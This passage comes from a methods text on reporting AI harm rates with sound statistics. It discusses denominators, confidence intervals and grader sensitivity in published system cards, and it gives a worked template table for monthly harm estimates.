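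The Claude 2 report from 2023 shows why it matters whether a rate is per prompt or per response. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. However, Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, but the rate per response can't be calculated from the published figures.

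The ChatGPT agent system card from July 2025 reports the share of outputs that OpenAI's automated graders did not flag as unsafe. Six of the eight categories in its standard test have a score of 1.000. The tables give neither the number of prompts nor an interval, so readers can't tell what harm rate a perfect score rules out. With 500 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the harm rate would be about 600 per 100,000, and with 5,000 it would be about 60. The card also describes two smaller manual tests and gives their sizes. The agent passed 8 of 8 tests on sharing sensitive data and 10 of 10 on high-stakes decisions, which is compatible with failure rates of up to 31% and 26%.

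OpenAI's more recent deployment simulations state their denominators, and their main gap is the missing human validation described in the previous section. The GPT-6 Astra card reports 34 flagged attempts on 54,218 coding tasks for Astra and 73 for its predecessor. These counts give Clopper–Pearson intervals of 43 to 88 and 106 to 169 per 100,000 tasks. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the sampled tasks, although it could reflect a change in what the grader misses. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to add that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

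### A completed report for the running example

Kaur proposes a template for reporting exact counts, the unit of analysis, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within groups and the strongest claim the data support. The report below adapts that template to live traffic, using the 2,000 human grades from earlier in this section. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Item | Entry |
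|---|---|
| Population | All 1,000,000 responses in one month, from 250,000 conversations among 50,000 users |
| Definition of harm | The written policy in force that month, applied to single responses |
| Automated grader | Named model, version and prompt, unchanged all month; it flagged 1,180 responses |
| Human grades | All 1,180 flagged responses, 640 random unflagged ones and 180 second readings |
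| Harm found | 180 of the 1,180 flagged responses and none of the 640 unflagged ones |
| Confirmed minimum for the month | 18, or 16 if both readers must agree |
| Best estimate | 20, if the grader catches 90% of harmful responses |
| Evidence for the 90% | It flagged 90 of 100 known harmful outputs, all from attack tests |
| 95% interval for similar future traffic | 15 to 26, allowing for chance, clustering by user and the 100 calibration outputs |
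| Not included in the interval | Disagreement between readers, and lower sensitivity in traffic than in attack tests |
| Sensitivity analysis | 36 if the grader catches half of all harm, 72 if it catches a quarter |
| One-sided 95% upper limit for the month, with no assumption about sensitivity | 484, if the human grades are correct |

If a system card has room for only one sentence, it could read: "People confirmed 18 harmful responses per 100,000, and we estimate 20 in total, but we cannot rule out a rate as high as 484 per 100,000 from our human checks alone."
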